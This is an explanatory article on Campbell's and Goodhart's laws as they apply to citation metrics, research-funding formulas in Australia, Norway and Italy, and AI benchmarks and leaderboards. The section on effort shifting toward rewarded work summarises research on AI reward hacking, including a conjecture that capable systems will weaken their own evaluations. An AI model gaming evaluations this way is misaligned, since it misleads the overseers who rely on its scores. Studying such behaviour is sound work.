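# Campbell's law in citation metrics and AI benchmarks: do scores stop tracking quality once they are used for selection?

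## Campbell's law, citation counts and AI benchmarks

Campbell's law is the claim that the more people use a statistic to make decisions, the less reliable it becomes and the more it distorts the activity it measures. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell proposed it in the 1970s, while writing about how governments could find out whether their social programmes work. Science has since provided something close to a test of the law, because universities and funding agencies came to base jobs and grants on how much scientists publish and how often they are cited. Developers of artificial intelligence now face similar pressure, because they compare their models by scores on public tests, and a high score brings customers and attention. There are decades of data on the effects of this pressure in research evaluation but far less in AI testing, so the older case interests people who want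 to know how informative an AI score is.

An indicator is a number that stands for something hard to observe directly, such as the quality of a scientist's research or the capability of a model. It becomes a selection target once jobs, money, purchases or prestige depend on it, because the people whose work it measures then have a reason to raise it.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The commonly quoted wording of Campbell's law comes from Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, which journals reprinted in 1979 and again as Campbell (2011). Campbell wrote that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". The first claim is about the indicator, and the second is about the activity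 it measures. Campbell referred to them as "these two laws", and it helps to treat them separately because either can hold without the other.

Both turn up in his account of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves. Under pressure to raise the rate, some officers failed to record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the crime, which made the rate inaccurate. The effect on plea bargaining, where a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment, was worse because it influenced how long people spent in prison. Drawing on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described burglars who were caught in the act and got lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that in many cases they had not committed them.

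Campbell's closest example to AI testing is the school achievement test. He thought such tests may well be good indicators of what pupils know when teaching is normal and aims at general competence. Once the scores become the goal of teaching, he argued, the tests lose their value as indicators and the teaching suffers too. His clearest evidence was an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, in which outside contractors taught undereducated children with teaching machines and individual lessons. The contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, but most people found the practice scandalous. Campbell added that educators were still arguing over whether a tutor could fairly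 drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. AI developers now face versions of both problems.

Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". The closest he came to a controlled comparison was between votes and census figures in Chicago. Elaborate safeguards protected the vote and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census figures more. Campbell thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the census to make political decisions. He also named exceptions. The census and the American cost-of-living index both seemed to him relatively immune to distortion, even though the government used the index. So the law is best read as a statement about pressure to distort a measure, and the damage that pressure does has to be checked case by case.

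Goodhart's law came out of central banking at about the same time. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable relationship to national income and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a pattern economists had seen in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he had intended a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. His remark is narrower than Campbell's because it concerns a relationship between two quantities and does not claim that the activity itself gets worse.

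The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is often credited to Goodhart, but the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper about the auditing of British universities. She was discussing examinations, where an upper-second-class degree became worse at distinguishing between students as everyone came to expect one. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark that Goodhart's term is now used so broadly that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably stated the idea first. Campbell's version is more useful for science and AI because it covers distortion of the work being measured as well as corruption of the measure.

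### Citation counts, impact factors and the h-index

A citation count is the number of later publications that list a given work among their references. Eugene Garfield, whose Institute for Scientific Information built the first large citation index, treated citations as a sign of use. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, quote his argument that scientists who frequently cite a journal's articles imply that they find useful information in it. Use is different from quality, since a paper can collect citations because it describes a handy method or because later papers keep pointing out that it is wrong.

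A journal's impact factor is roughly its average number of citations per article. It is the number of citations received in one year by items the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of citable items (research articles and reviews) it published in those two years. *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor* (Garfield, 2006) gives figures for the medical journal *JAMA*. In 2004, items that *JAMA* had published in 2002 and 2003 received 18,648 citations. It had published 751 articles in those two years, so its impact factor was 18,648 / 751, or about 24.8.

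The journal impact factor was designed to help choose journals, not to judge scientists. *History of the journal impact factor* (Archambault and Larivière, 2009) traces the method to a 1927 study in which Gross and Gross counted 3,633 references in one year of a chemistry journal to work out which journals a small American college library needed. Garfield and Sher created the impact factor to help select journals for their citation index, because a simple count of articles or citations would have passed over small but influential journals. When Garfield's institute began publishing the figures for journals in general in 1975, he presented them largely as a help to librarians deciding what to hold.

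Evaluators also used journal impact factors to judge researchers. Ewing (2006), in *Measuring Journals*, wrote that the impact factor had far outgrown its original purpose, and quoted an article that described its role in hiring, tenure and grants as crucial. In some places it also directly determined pay. Archambault and Larivière describe bonuses in Pakistan of between $1,000 and $20,000, based on the combined impact factor of the journals a researcher had published in. The Institute of Biophysics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences paid 2,000 yuan per impact-factor point for papers in journals with impact factors between 3 and 5, and 7,000 yuan per point for those above 10. A paper in a journal with an impact factor of 4 therefore earned 8,000 yuan, while one in a journal with an impact factor of 12 earned 84,000. Since biomedical papers attract far more citations than mathematical ones,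 a mathematician who published in the field's best journal could still expect only a small bonus.

Garfield called it "rather dubious" to judge a recent paper by its journal's citation average, because a fifth of the articles may account for four fifths of the citations. He understood why a busy committee would be tempted to do this, since such a paper may not have had time to gather citations.

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 for evaluating scientists, so the usual complaint about the impact factor, that people misuse a tool built for librarians, does not apply to it. The h-index is the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. A scientist whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. In *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, Hirsch argued that universities and funders with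 limited resources often need such a number, "even if potentially distasteful", for hiring, promotion and grants. *Follow the Index* (2022) quotes his suggested thresholds of about 12 for tenure at a major American research university and about 18 for a full professorship, and reports that many science administrators promptly took up the suggestion. Fifteen years after proposing the index, Hirsch wrote that it could "fail spectacularly" and have severe unintended consequences.

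### Benchmarks, leaderboards and the people who consult them

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns from training data, a large body of text and other material, as software adjusts the model's internal settings to improve its outputs. Testers then assess the model on a test set, a collection of questions or tasks that should not appear in the training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. The score is useful mainly as an indicator of how the model would do on other questions. Contamination, the presence of the benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, can make the score unreliable for that purpose. A held-out test uses material that developers could not prepare for,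 and is used to check scores on benchmarks where preparation was possible.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Some leaderboards rank models by benchmark score, while others, such as Chatbot Arena, rank them by votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site combines these votes into a rating for each model.

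Companies choosing a model for a task often rely on these rankings, according to *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026). Laboratories use scores to advertise their models and to choose which candidate version to release. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models, it tested numerous private variants on Chatbot Arena, and the variant it submitted differed substantially from the models it released. The case that investors also use scores rests more on inference. Outsiders have few ways to compare laboratories, and a public score is a convenient one, but it is hard to say how much money investors move because of it.

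Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by word of mouth. Seven of the eight said that developers can game fixed benchmarks, and five raised the possibility of rigged votes on arena-style sites, though all eight still preferred the voting sites to the fixed tests. The study's main finding is that participants kept consulting rankings they did not trust. One compared a ranking to "a prior", a starting guess that narrows down which models to try.

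Eight interviews are weak evidence. The authors write that all eight participants both distrusted and used leaderboards, but their own tally lists six, and only three described using a leaderboard to filter models. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. A ranking may still influence them through a colleague who reads it, but the interviews do not show how often that happens.

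All three specialists in natural language processing, the field that studies language models most directly, said that peer reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art models. The participants who worked on human–computer interaction, or on systems and privacy, felt no such pressure. This expectation matters because Campbell's law depends on whether people use a measure, whatever they believe about it. A researcher who thinks a ranking is nonsense but needs to include the top-ranked model to satisfy reviewers adds to the pressure on that ranking, just as a researcher who trusts it does. Many scientists who dismiss impact factors are in the same position when they decide where to submit their work.

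### Inflated scores, wrong rankings and distorted work

People who complain that a score no longer means anything may have quite different complaints in mind.

Level inflation means that scores rise more than the quality or capability they are supposed to measure. An editor who presses authors to cite the journal raises its impact factor without improving its papers. A model that has learned a benchmark's answers from its training data scores higher on that benchmark but not on new questions.

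Rank distortion means that the order changes for reasons other than quality or capability, and it does not require cheating. A laboratory blog at Washington State University recounts how *Acta Crystallographica Section A* published an article inviting users of a popular set of programs to cite the article. Users cited it more than 6,600 times, and the journal's impact factor rose from 2.051 in 2008 to 49.926 in 2009, above those of *Nature* and *Science*. The journal's second-most-cited article of 2008 had 28 citations. AI rankings can be similarly fragile. Sadeghi and colleagues cite experiments in which just changing the order of the answer options changed the models' rankings.

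Process distortion means that an activity changes to suit the indicator and serves its purpose less well. Campbell described employment offices that rated their staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. An AI laboratory distorts its work in the same way if it spends months on the subjects of a popular benchmark while its users struggle with something else.

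Using a score for selection can inflate it, scramble the ranking or distort what a field works on, and each can happen without the others. Suppose leaked questions add ten points to every model's score on a leaderboard. The order stays the same, so a customer who only wants the best model still picks the right one, but anyone who reads the score as the share of such questions a model can really answer is misled. On a voting site, ratings come from wins over other models, so one model's gain is another's loss, and rigged votes can scramble the order without raising the average. Every score can also be accurate and every model correctly ranked while the field has drifted toward small, measurable gains and away from riskier, longer-term work.

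Campbell's law covers both corruption of the indicator, which includes inflated levels and distorted rankings, and distortion of the process the indicator is meant to monitor. The two require different evidence. A good held-out test can expose an inflated score or a wrong ranking, but only examining the work itself can reveal what scientists or laboratories stopped doing in order to earn the score.

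## How rewarding a score can weaken its link to what it measures

Suppose that a contestant's score S is the sum of two parts:

S = C + G

C is what the evaluator wants to know, such as the quality of a scientist's research or the capability of an AI model. G is everything else that moves the score, including luck, a fashionable research topic and deliberate attempts to raise it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) used this equation to study when a measure stops being useful. One example was the citation count as a stand-in for being a good scientist.

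### A score as capability plus everything else

The simplest case is one where C and G are independent of each other and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. The standard deviation says how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. The squared correlation between score and capability is then

var(C) / (var(C) + var(G))

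This fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in capability. It also determines how much to discount a high score, because a contestant who scores s points above the average has an expected capability of the fraction times s.

With standard deviations of 1 for C and 0.5 for G, the fraction is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. A contestant who scores 3 therefore has an expected capability of 2.4. The remaining 0.6 comes from luck rather than cheating, because the highest scorers are usually somewhat lucky as well as capable.

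Now suppose the score is used to decide who gets money or jobs, and contestants start to game it to different degrees. If this raises the standard deviation of G to 1.5, the fraction falls to 1 / 3.25, or 0.31, and a score of 3 implies a capability of only 0.92. Part of the drop occurs because a score of 3 is easier to reach. About one contestant in 21 now gets there, compared with one in 270 before. But an evaluator who looks only at rank also learns less about capability. The rank that used to imply a capability of 2.4 now implies about 1.5. If the evaluator picks two contestants at random, the one with the higher score is the more capable one 69% of the time, down from 85%.

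This much damage requires a lot of gaming. If the gaming is unrelated to the luck already in the scores, its standard deviation has to be about 1.4, so contestants differ more in how much they game than in how capable they are. Gaming with a standard deviation of 0.5 would only lower the fraction from 0.80 to 0.67.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model how a score becomes less reliable as rewards depend on it more strongly, which is in line with Campbell's claim about indicators. In their model, a contestant's score is what it would have been without any incentive, plus the contestant's gaming ability multiplied by how strongly the reward depends on the score. In one example, gaming ability varies as much as true quality and is unrelated to it. With no reward, all of the variation in scores reflects quality. The share falls to 74% if the reward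 rises by 0.59 for each point, and to half if it rises by one for each point.

The same example shows why evaluators may give a score too much weight even when they know about the gaming. An evaluator who keeps re-estimating what scores are worth and adjusting the reward to match ends up at about 0.68 per point. The lower reward, 0.59, would match quality most accurately because it gives contestants less reason to game. But once gaming falls, the scores look more trustworthy than that reward implies, so the evaluator is constantly tempted to raise it again.

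### Gaming by everyone and gaming by some

Gaming distorts the ranking only if some contestants do more of it than others. If every contestant finds a way to add 2 points, all scores rise but the ranking stays the same. The correlation between score and capability stays at 0.89, the square root of 0.80, but a score of 3 now implies a capability of 0.8 instead of 2.4. Frankel and Kartik likewise find that scores in their model lose no information if all contestants are equally good at gaming.

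Who games the score also matters. Frankel and Kartik suggest that on a shopping site, the sellers who pay for fake reviews may also be the ones who cut corners on their products, so gaming falls as quality rises. They expect the opposite in school testing, because pupils from better-off families tend to have both better schooling and more help with test preparation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal model to cases like these. If cov is the covariance of C and G (positive when they rise together, negative when one falls as the other rises), the expected capability at a high score s is roughly

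s × (var(C) + cov) / (var(C) + var(G) + 2cov)

The table applies this to the running example, with a correlation between C and G of 0.5 or −0.5 in the last two rows.

| Situation | Correlation of score with capability | Expected capability at a score of 3 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little gaming (G has standard deviation 0.5) | 0.89 | 2.4 | 85% |
| The same, but everyone adds 2 points | 0.89 | 0.8 | 85% |
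| Unequal gaming, unrelated to capability (G has standard deviation 1.5) | 0.55 | 0.92 | 69% |
| Unequal gaming, more of it by capable contestants | 0.80 | 1.1 | 80% |
| Unequal gaming, more of it by weak contestants | 0.19 | 0.43 | 56% |

The ranking stays mostly correct when the more capable contestants game more, although the gaps between contestants look larger than they are. It is only slightly better than chance when the weaker ones do. A small amount of gaming by capable contestants can improve the ranking. If G has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with capability, the correlation between score and capability rises from 0.89 to 0.94, while the capability implied by a score of 3 falls from 2.4 to 2.1.

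It is hard to say in advance which case fits AI laboratories. A rich laboratory probably has both better models and more staff to tune them for a benchmark, but one that has fallen behind has more to gain from a flattering score.

### Weak correlations among top scorers

Even when nobody games a score, it can look much less useful for telling contestants apart if you examine only the best of them. Statisticians call this range restriction.

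In the original example, with little gaming, the correlation between score and capability is 0.89. Selecting roughly the top 1% of contestants leaves a group whose scores have about 30% of the original standard deviation. Among contestants with the same score, the variance in capability remains 0.20, because selecting by score doesn't reduce it. The variance in capability associated with the score shrinks from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.3², or 0.072. The squared correlation within the group is therefore 0.072 / 0.272, or 0.26, and the correlation is about 0.51.

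Once a score decides who gets hired or published, researchers often have data only on the people who succeeded. If they compare the correlation between score and quality among all candidates in the early years with the correlation among only successful candidates later, they will find a steep decline that has nothing to do with gaming but can easily be mistaken for Campbell's law.

The correlation also falls if the contestants really become more alike. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that as a scientific field matures and improvements get smaller, reviewers' scores track the quality of papers less well, even if every reviewer is honest. In the running example, cutting the standard deviation of capability from 1 to 0.3 and leaving G unchanged again gives a correlation of 0.51. A leaderboard whose leading models are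 about equally good would have the same problem.

Choosing top scorers can still make sense when the correlation among them is weak. In the normal model, the correlation approaches zero as the evaluator becomes more selective, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it falls extremely slowly, and expected capability keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign".

The outcome can be much worse if G occasionally takes enormous values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a case where quality has an upper limit and G follows a power law, which makes extreme values far more common than under a bell curve. Being more selective at first raises the average quality of those chosen, but past a certain point it lowers that average, until the evaluator does no better than choosing at random, because nearly all the highest scores come from extreme values of G. They warn that with such distributions it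 can be counterproductive to select fewer than the top 14%, even when the overall correlation is 0.99. If quality has more extreme values than G, the highest scores are excellent guides to quality.

The crystallography article that raised its journal's impact factor above that of *Nature* is an outlier of this kind. This danger is greater for citation counts than for benchmark scores given as percentages, which cannot exceed 100. How often real measures fail this badly is an open question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on it.

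### Four routes from a good measure to a bad one

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can separate it from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

In the regressional route, choosing high scores also means choosing favourable noise, which explains the discount from 3 to 2.4 in the running example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. A laboratory that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the highest score benefits from noise in the same way.

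The extremal route occurs when a measure's values go beyond the range in which people checked it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Someone who has learned from ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from a storm.

In the causal route, somebody changes a feature that had correlated with quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, software that grades another model's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model may learn to grade longer answers higher. Choosing answers by grade then produces longer answers that are no better.

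The adversarial route involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. They class Campbell's law as adversarial because it concerns people who try to corrupt a measure used to judge them.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional route does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. This is a good objection when judging citation counts and benchmarks, because high scorers on any imperfect measure turn out worse, on average, than their scores suggest, even when nobody knows that anyone is measuring. The shortfall is evidence for Campbell's law only if it is larger than noise alone would produce.

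### Effort shifts toward whatever earns a reward

People can also respond to a reward by working honestly on the rewarded part of their job and neglecting the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of this, in which an employer pays a worker to do several tasks, some easy to measure and others hard. In the main version, the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention the tasks take, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

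They illustrate the problem with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Critics thought teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the test. The model shows that the critics' remedy, a fixed wage, can be the best contract even when good measures exist for some of the work and employees respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the case for a bonus on the measurable one. The model does not show which effect is larger in a real school.

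A score can rise because of a real improvement while the work as a whole gets worse. Suppose a researcher divides a fixed amount of effort between two equally important qualities, novelty and reliability, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split maximizes their sum. If a reward for novelty makes the researcher care twice as much about novelty as about reliability, the researcher will spend 80% of the effort on novelty. Novelty then rises by 26%, reliability falls by 37%, and their sum falls by 5%. A held-out test of novelty would not reveal this loss, because the gain in novelty is real. However, if the reward also increased the researcher's total effort by a ninth, the sum would return to its original level.

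A study of teacher incentives in Kenya, quoted by Pollock in *Teaching to the Test*, suggests that extra effort can go entirely to the measured task. Teachers in the programme did not attend school more often, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Their pupils' scores rose at first, then fell back to about the comparison group's level once the programme ended.

You and colleagues add that this shift can begin before scores show any sign of trouble. In their model, reviewers check some papers thoroughly and judge the rest on appearances, so effort spent on appearances helps an author only when reviewers don't check thoroughly. If thorough checks become rare enough, an author who cares only about the score has no reason to work on making the research sound. Whether this happens does not depend on how noisy the reviewers' scores are. A conference's scores could therefore still track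 quality well even if its authors had already lost their incentive to provide it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI and prove that an AI system will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation leaves out. The proof assumes that the evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, that the system has limited resources and that the evaluation has some influence on the system's behaviour. These assumptions are mild, but the result depends largely on how the model represents that influence, because the representation gives the unmeasured qualities too little weight from the start. Wang and Huang also expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, since evaluators have to check how the tools work in combination, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with a hundred.

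Wang and Huang call this the "Goodhart regime", in which a system games an evaluation that stays fixed. They contrast it with a "Campbell regime", in which the system also weakens the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. They suggest that a system would move from the first to the second once it became capable enough, because further effort on the task would bring diminishing gains and weakening the evaluation would bring larger ones. This prediction is a conjecture that relies on an assumption about how evaluations deteriorate as systems improve, and Wang and Huang have only a partial proof. The names are a little misleading, since Campbell's own examples include gaming a fixed test, as the contractors in Texarkana did when they taught pupils the answers.

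### Evidence that the reward caused the decline

To attribute a weaker correlation to the use of a score for selection, a study needs to show that the decline began after the reward was introduced. It also needs a comparison group for whom the same score carried no reward, measured over the same range of ability, because range restriction could otherwise explain the difference. Finally, it needs to check the score against another outcome that nobody had a reason to inflate. Neal (2011) makes a similar argument about schools in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, where he says that separate tests with nothing at stake are a more reliable guide to what pupils know because teachers have no incentive to coach for them.

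In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) came close to this ideal by studying a Brazilian school exam called the ENEM. The government created it to inform the public about the quality of high schools, so at first it had little effect on a pupil's future. Between 2009 and 2017, Brazil's federal universities, which are free and highly selective, adopted it as their entrance exam. Because the timing varied by state and most Brazilians study close to home, the exam could decide a pupil's university place in one state and matter much less in another in the same year. The researchers compared how results changed across states as the universities adopted the exam. They looked only at final-year pupils who would probably have taken it anyway, so that changes in who sat the exam would not distort the comparison. They checked the scores against records of who stayed in college and who graduated.

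The gap in exam scores between private and public school pupils grew by about 10%, which fits the common complaint that wealthier families buy better preparation. But the scores' correlation with staying in college and graduating also rose, by roughly 10% to 30% depending on the outcome. It rose even among students on the same college programmes, so the increase cannot be explained only by high scorers getting into better universities. Private school pupils improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most in those that best predicted college success. Much of the preparation seems to have taught something useful or revealed which pupils were willing to work. Campbell had expected achievement tests to lose their value in this situation.

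## What happened when governments tied money and promotion to publication and citation counts

In the mid-1990s Australia began paying its universities for their publications, and in 2012 Italy began requiring would-be professors in the sciences to pass thresholds based on publications and citations. Each reform applied to the whole country at once, whereas Brazil's universities adopted the ENEM at different times in different states, which gave researchers a comparison group. Researchers studying Australia and Italy have had to use other countries, or people in the same country who had less to gain from the new rules, as comparison groups, and they disagree about what happened.

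### Australia's payments per publication

In the 1990s the Australian government set aside about 5% of its operating grants to universities for research. It divided this money by a formula that at first counted only the research income each university had raised elsewhere. In 1995 the government added publications and postgraduate students to the formula.

Linda Butler of the Australian National University calculated in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004) that each publication earned a university 761 Australian dollars in 1996 and 3,307 dollars in 2002. The amount rose because the government had begun to distribute far more money on the basis of publications. Papers had to appear in peer-reviewed journals to count, but a groundbreaking paper in *Nature* earned no more than a routine one in a minor journal. The money went to universities rather than scientists,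 but Butler told a government review in *Higher Education at the Crossroads* (2002) that many universities used the same formula to divide it among faculties, departments and even individual researchers.

Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of scientific journals, had risen by 25% in a decade. But the country's citation impact had fallen from sixth among 11 developed countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and it was still falling further behind ninth place. Butler blamed a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding depended on the number of publications and very little on their quality.

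Citation impact here means a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers (Gareev and Peker, 2023, *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*). It can fall even when a country's research attracts more citations. Australia's share of papers rose from 2.2% to nearly 2.8% in the 1990s, according to LabOnline's *The performance of Australian science*. If its share of citations had risen from 2.2% to 2.5%, its citation impact would have dropped from 1.0 to about 0.89.

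To see where the extra papers appeared, Butler sorted journals into four groups by average citations per paper and calculated Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group. The table shows how much those shares changed before and after 1993, when universities began reporting their publications to the government.

| Journal group | Change from 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change from 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
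|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Suppose a university starts with 25 papers in each group and its output grows at the rates in the last column. Its total rises from 100 papers to about 150, with 7 more in the most cited journals and 25 more in the least cited. The average standing of the journals it publishes in falls, even though it publishes more papers in the most cited ones.

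The best evidence that the funding formula contributed to this change comes from Australian researchers outside universities. Butler found no similar turning point in hospitals, government agencies or the national research organisation CSIRO, none of which received money under the formula. These institutions differ from universities in many ways, but a cause such as a change in the database's coverage of journals should have affected them too. Among universities, the pattern appeared in most fields, although growth in the physical sciences was more evenly spread. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers were rising no faster than before.

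Some of the growth may have come from researchers sending papers they would have written anyway to journals in the Science Citation Index or its sister databases. They had a reason to do so because auditors accepted any journal in these databases as peer reviewed, while universities had to prove that other journals were.

### A decline that began before the payments

The dates are a problem for Butler's best-known finding. Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, but the formula did not include publications until 1995, and the payments for 1996 rewarded papers from 1993 and 1994. The payments can explain the fall only if universities changed their behaviour in advance.

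In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated Butler's analysis with longer data series and rejected her conclusion. They found little support for it even when they reconstructed her own data. They argued that Australia's share of papers and the quality of its research both rose after the reforms, so any effect that paying for output had on quality was positive.

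Purnell (2019) reports in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* that critics also argued Butler had looked at the data too soon after the policy changed. Butler replied that universities knew about the changes and were responding to them long before they formally took effect. She also rejected the assumption that research in low-impact journals must be low quality.

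Her reply about timing is plausible, because at least one university had adopted its own publication formula in the late 1980s. Butler compared it with a university that had similar research interests but instead chose to invest in selected disciplines and recruit promising young researchers. The first university's citation impact fell faster and for longer than the average for Australian universities, while the second's improved considerably in the 1990s. This comparison is weak evidence against the formula, because the first university's decline began from a peak in 1985, before it adopted the formula, and the second university's new recruits might have raised its impact under any funding rule.

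According to Gareev and Peker, Martin (2017) tried to reconcile the two sides in *When social scientists disagree* and thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. Van den Besselaar and colleagues described her as claiming that Australia's total impact had fallen relative to other countries, but her figures were for citations per paper. This does not settle the dispute, because the critics believe citations per paper rose too.

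Both sides accept citations as a fairly reliable guide to quality for groups as large as a country. This is a safer assumption in Australia than in Italy, because the Australian formula paid for publications and gave nobody a new reason to inflate citations. But even with the same data, judging quality by citations can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by journals. Gareev and Peker studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021 and found that regions whose papers were highly cited for their field tended to publish more, while regions with a larger share of papers in top journals tended to publish less.

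There is fairly strong evidence that Australian universities shifted toward less cited journals, and the payments probably contributed. It is much less clear that Australian research got worse. The later rise in citations that the critics describe does not show that the payments helped, either, because nobody knows how Australia would have done without them.

In 1999 the government proposed dropping publications from the formula because counting them seemed to have encouraged quantity at the expense of quality. It backed down after the universities' vice-chancellors argued for keeping them. More than half of the universities were earning an above-average share of their research money through publications, and one earned over 40% of it that way.

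### Rules that reward some publications more than others

Norway also tied university funding to publications, but it paid more for those in a higher tier of journals and other outlets. The review *Science of science* (2022) reports that Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared Norway with Australia in 2016 and found in Norway neither the fall in citation impact nor the shift toward low-impact journals that occurred in Australia.

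Researchers also dispute whether Norway avoided Australia's mistake. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the evidence in the comparison contradicts the claim that Norway's system worked better. And if van den Besselaar and colleagues are right about Australia, quality did not decline there, so Norway had no such decline to avoid.

Other countries provide better evidence that researchers respond to the details of a rule. From 1989 Spain paid salary bonuses to scientists who published in roughly the top third of journals in their field, and Spanish output in international journals rose well above its earlier trend. Butler pointed out that this was what Spain had wanted. From 2012 Indonesia's promotion guidelines encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed outlets, but did not distinguish between journal articles and conference papers, which are often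 quicker to publish. The proportion of conference papers then rose far above the global norm. Purnell found nothing similar elsewhere in Southeast Asia and thought the promotion rules were the most likely explanation.

### Italy's thresholds for becoming a professor

Italy's reform affected individual careers more directly. Under a 2010 law, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor must first obtain a national qualification called the habilitation. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich describe the process in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019). In the natural sciences, medicine and engineering, the national evaluation agency sets thresholds for a candidate's number of journal articles, number of citations and h-index. Candidates generally have to pass two of the three before a committee of five professors makes the final decision. At first, each threshold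 was the median for people who already held the rank, so a candidate for full professor generally had to outscore half of the existing full professors on two measures.

Two of the three measures depend on citations, and the agency counts self-citations. A scientist whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. The scientist can raise it to 5 by writing two new papers that both cite the paper with 3 citations, as long as one of them also cites the paper with 4.

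Scientists can also form citation clubs, informal groups whose members cite one another to raise their scores. Clubs are harder to detect than self-citation because the members may never have written a paper together. Baccini and colleagues therefore looked at citations between papers from the same country, which include self-citations and most of the citations a national club would produce.

They call their measure inwardness. It is the percentage of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with at least one author in the same country:

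Inwardness = 100 × (citations from the same country / all citations)

Some inwardness is normal, since scientists build on their own work and that of nearby colleagues. Large countries also tend to have more of it because they produce more papers that can cite one another. Evidence of gaming therefore has to come from an unusual change over time.

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000 to 30.73% in 2016, moving Italy from sixth to second among the 11 countries in the study. Until 2008 it had grown only slightly faster than elsewhere. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.29 percentage points, the most of any country and more than twice the average of 3.55 points for the other ten. Germany had the next largest rise, at 5.47 points. If Italy's inwardness had risen by only the other countries' average after 2008, it would have been about 26% in 2016. Raising it from 26% to 30.73% would take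 roughly 7 extra domestic citations for every 100 citations that Italian papers would otherwise have received.

More international collaboration could raise Italy's inwardness without any gaming or other change in how Italians cite. If Italian and French scientists write a paper together, a later citation from any French paper counts as a same-country citation for Italy as well as for France. Baccini and colleagues checked for this and found no unusual increase in Italian collaboration. By the end of the period, Italy collaborated the least of the European countries they studied, yet had the highest inwardness.

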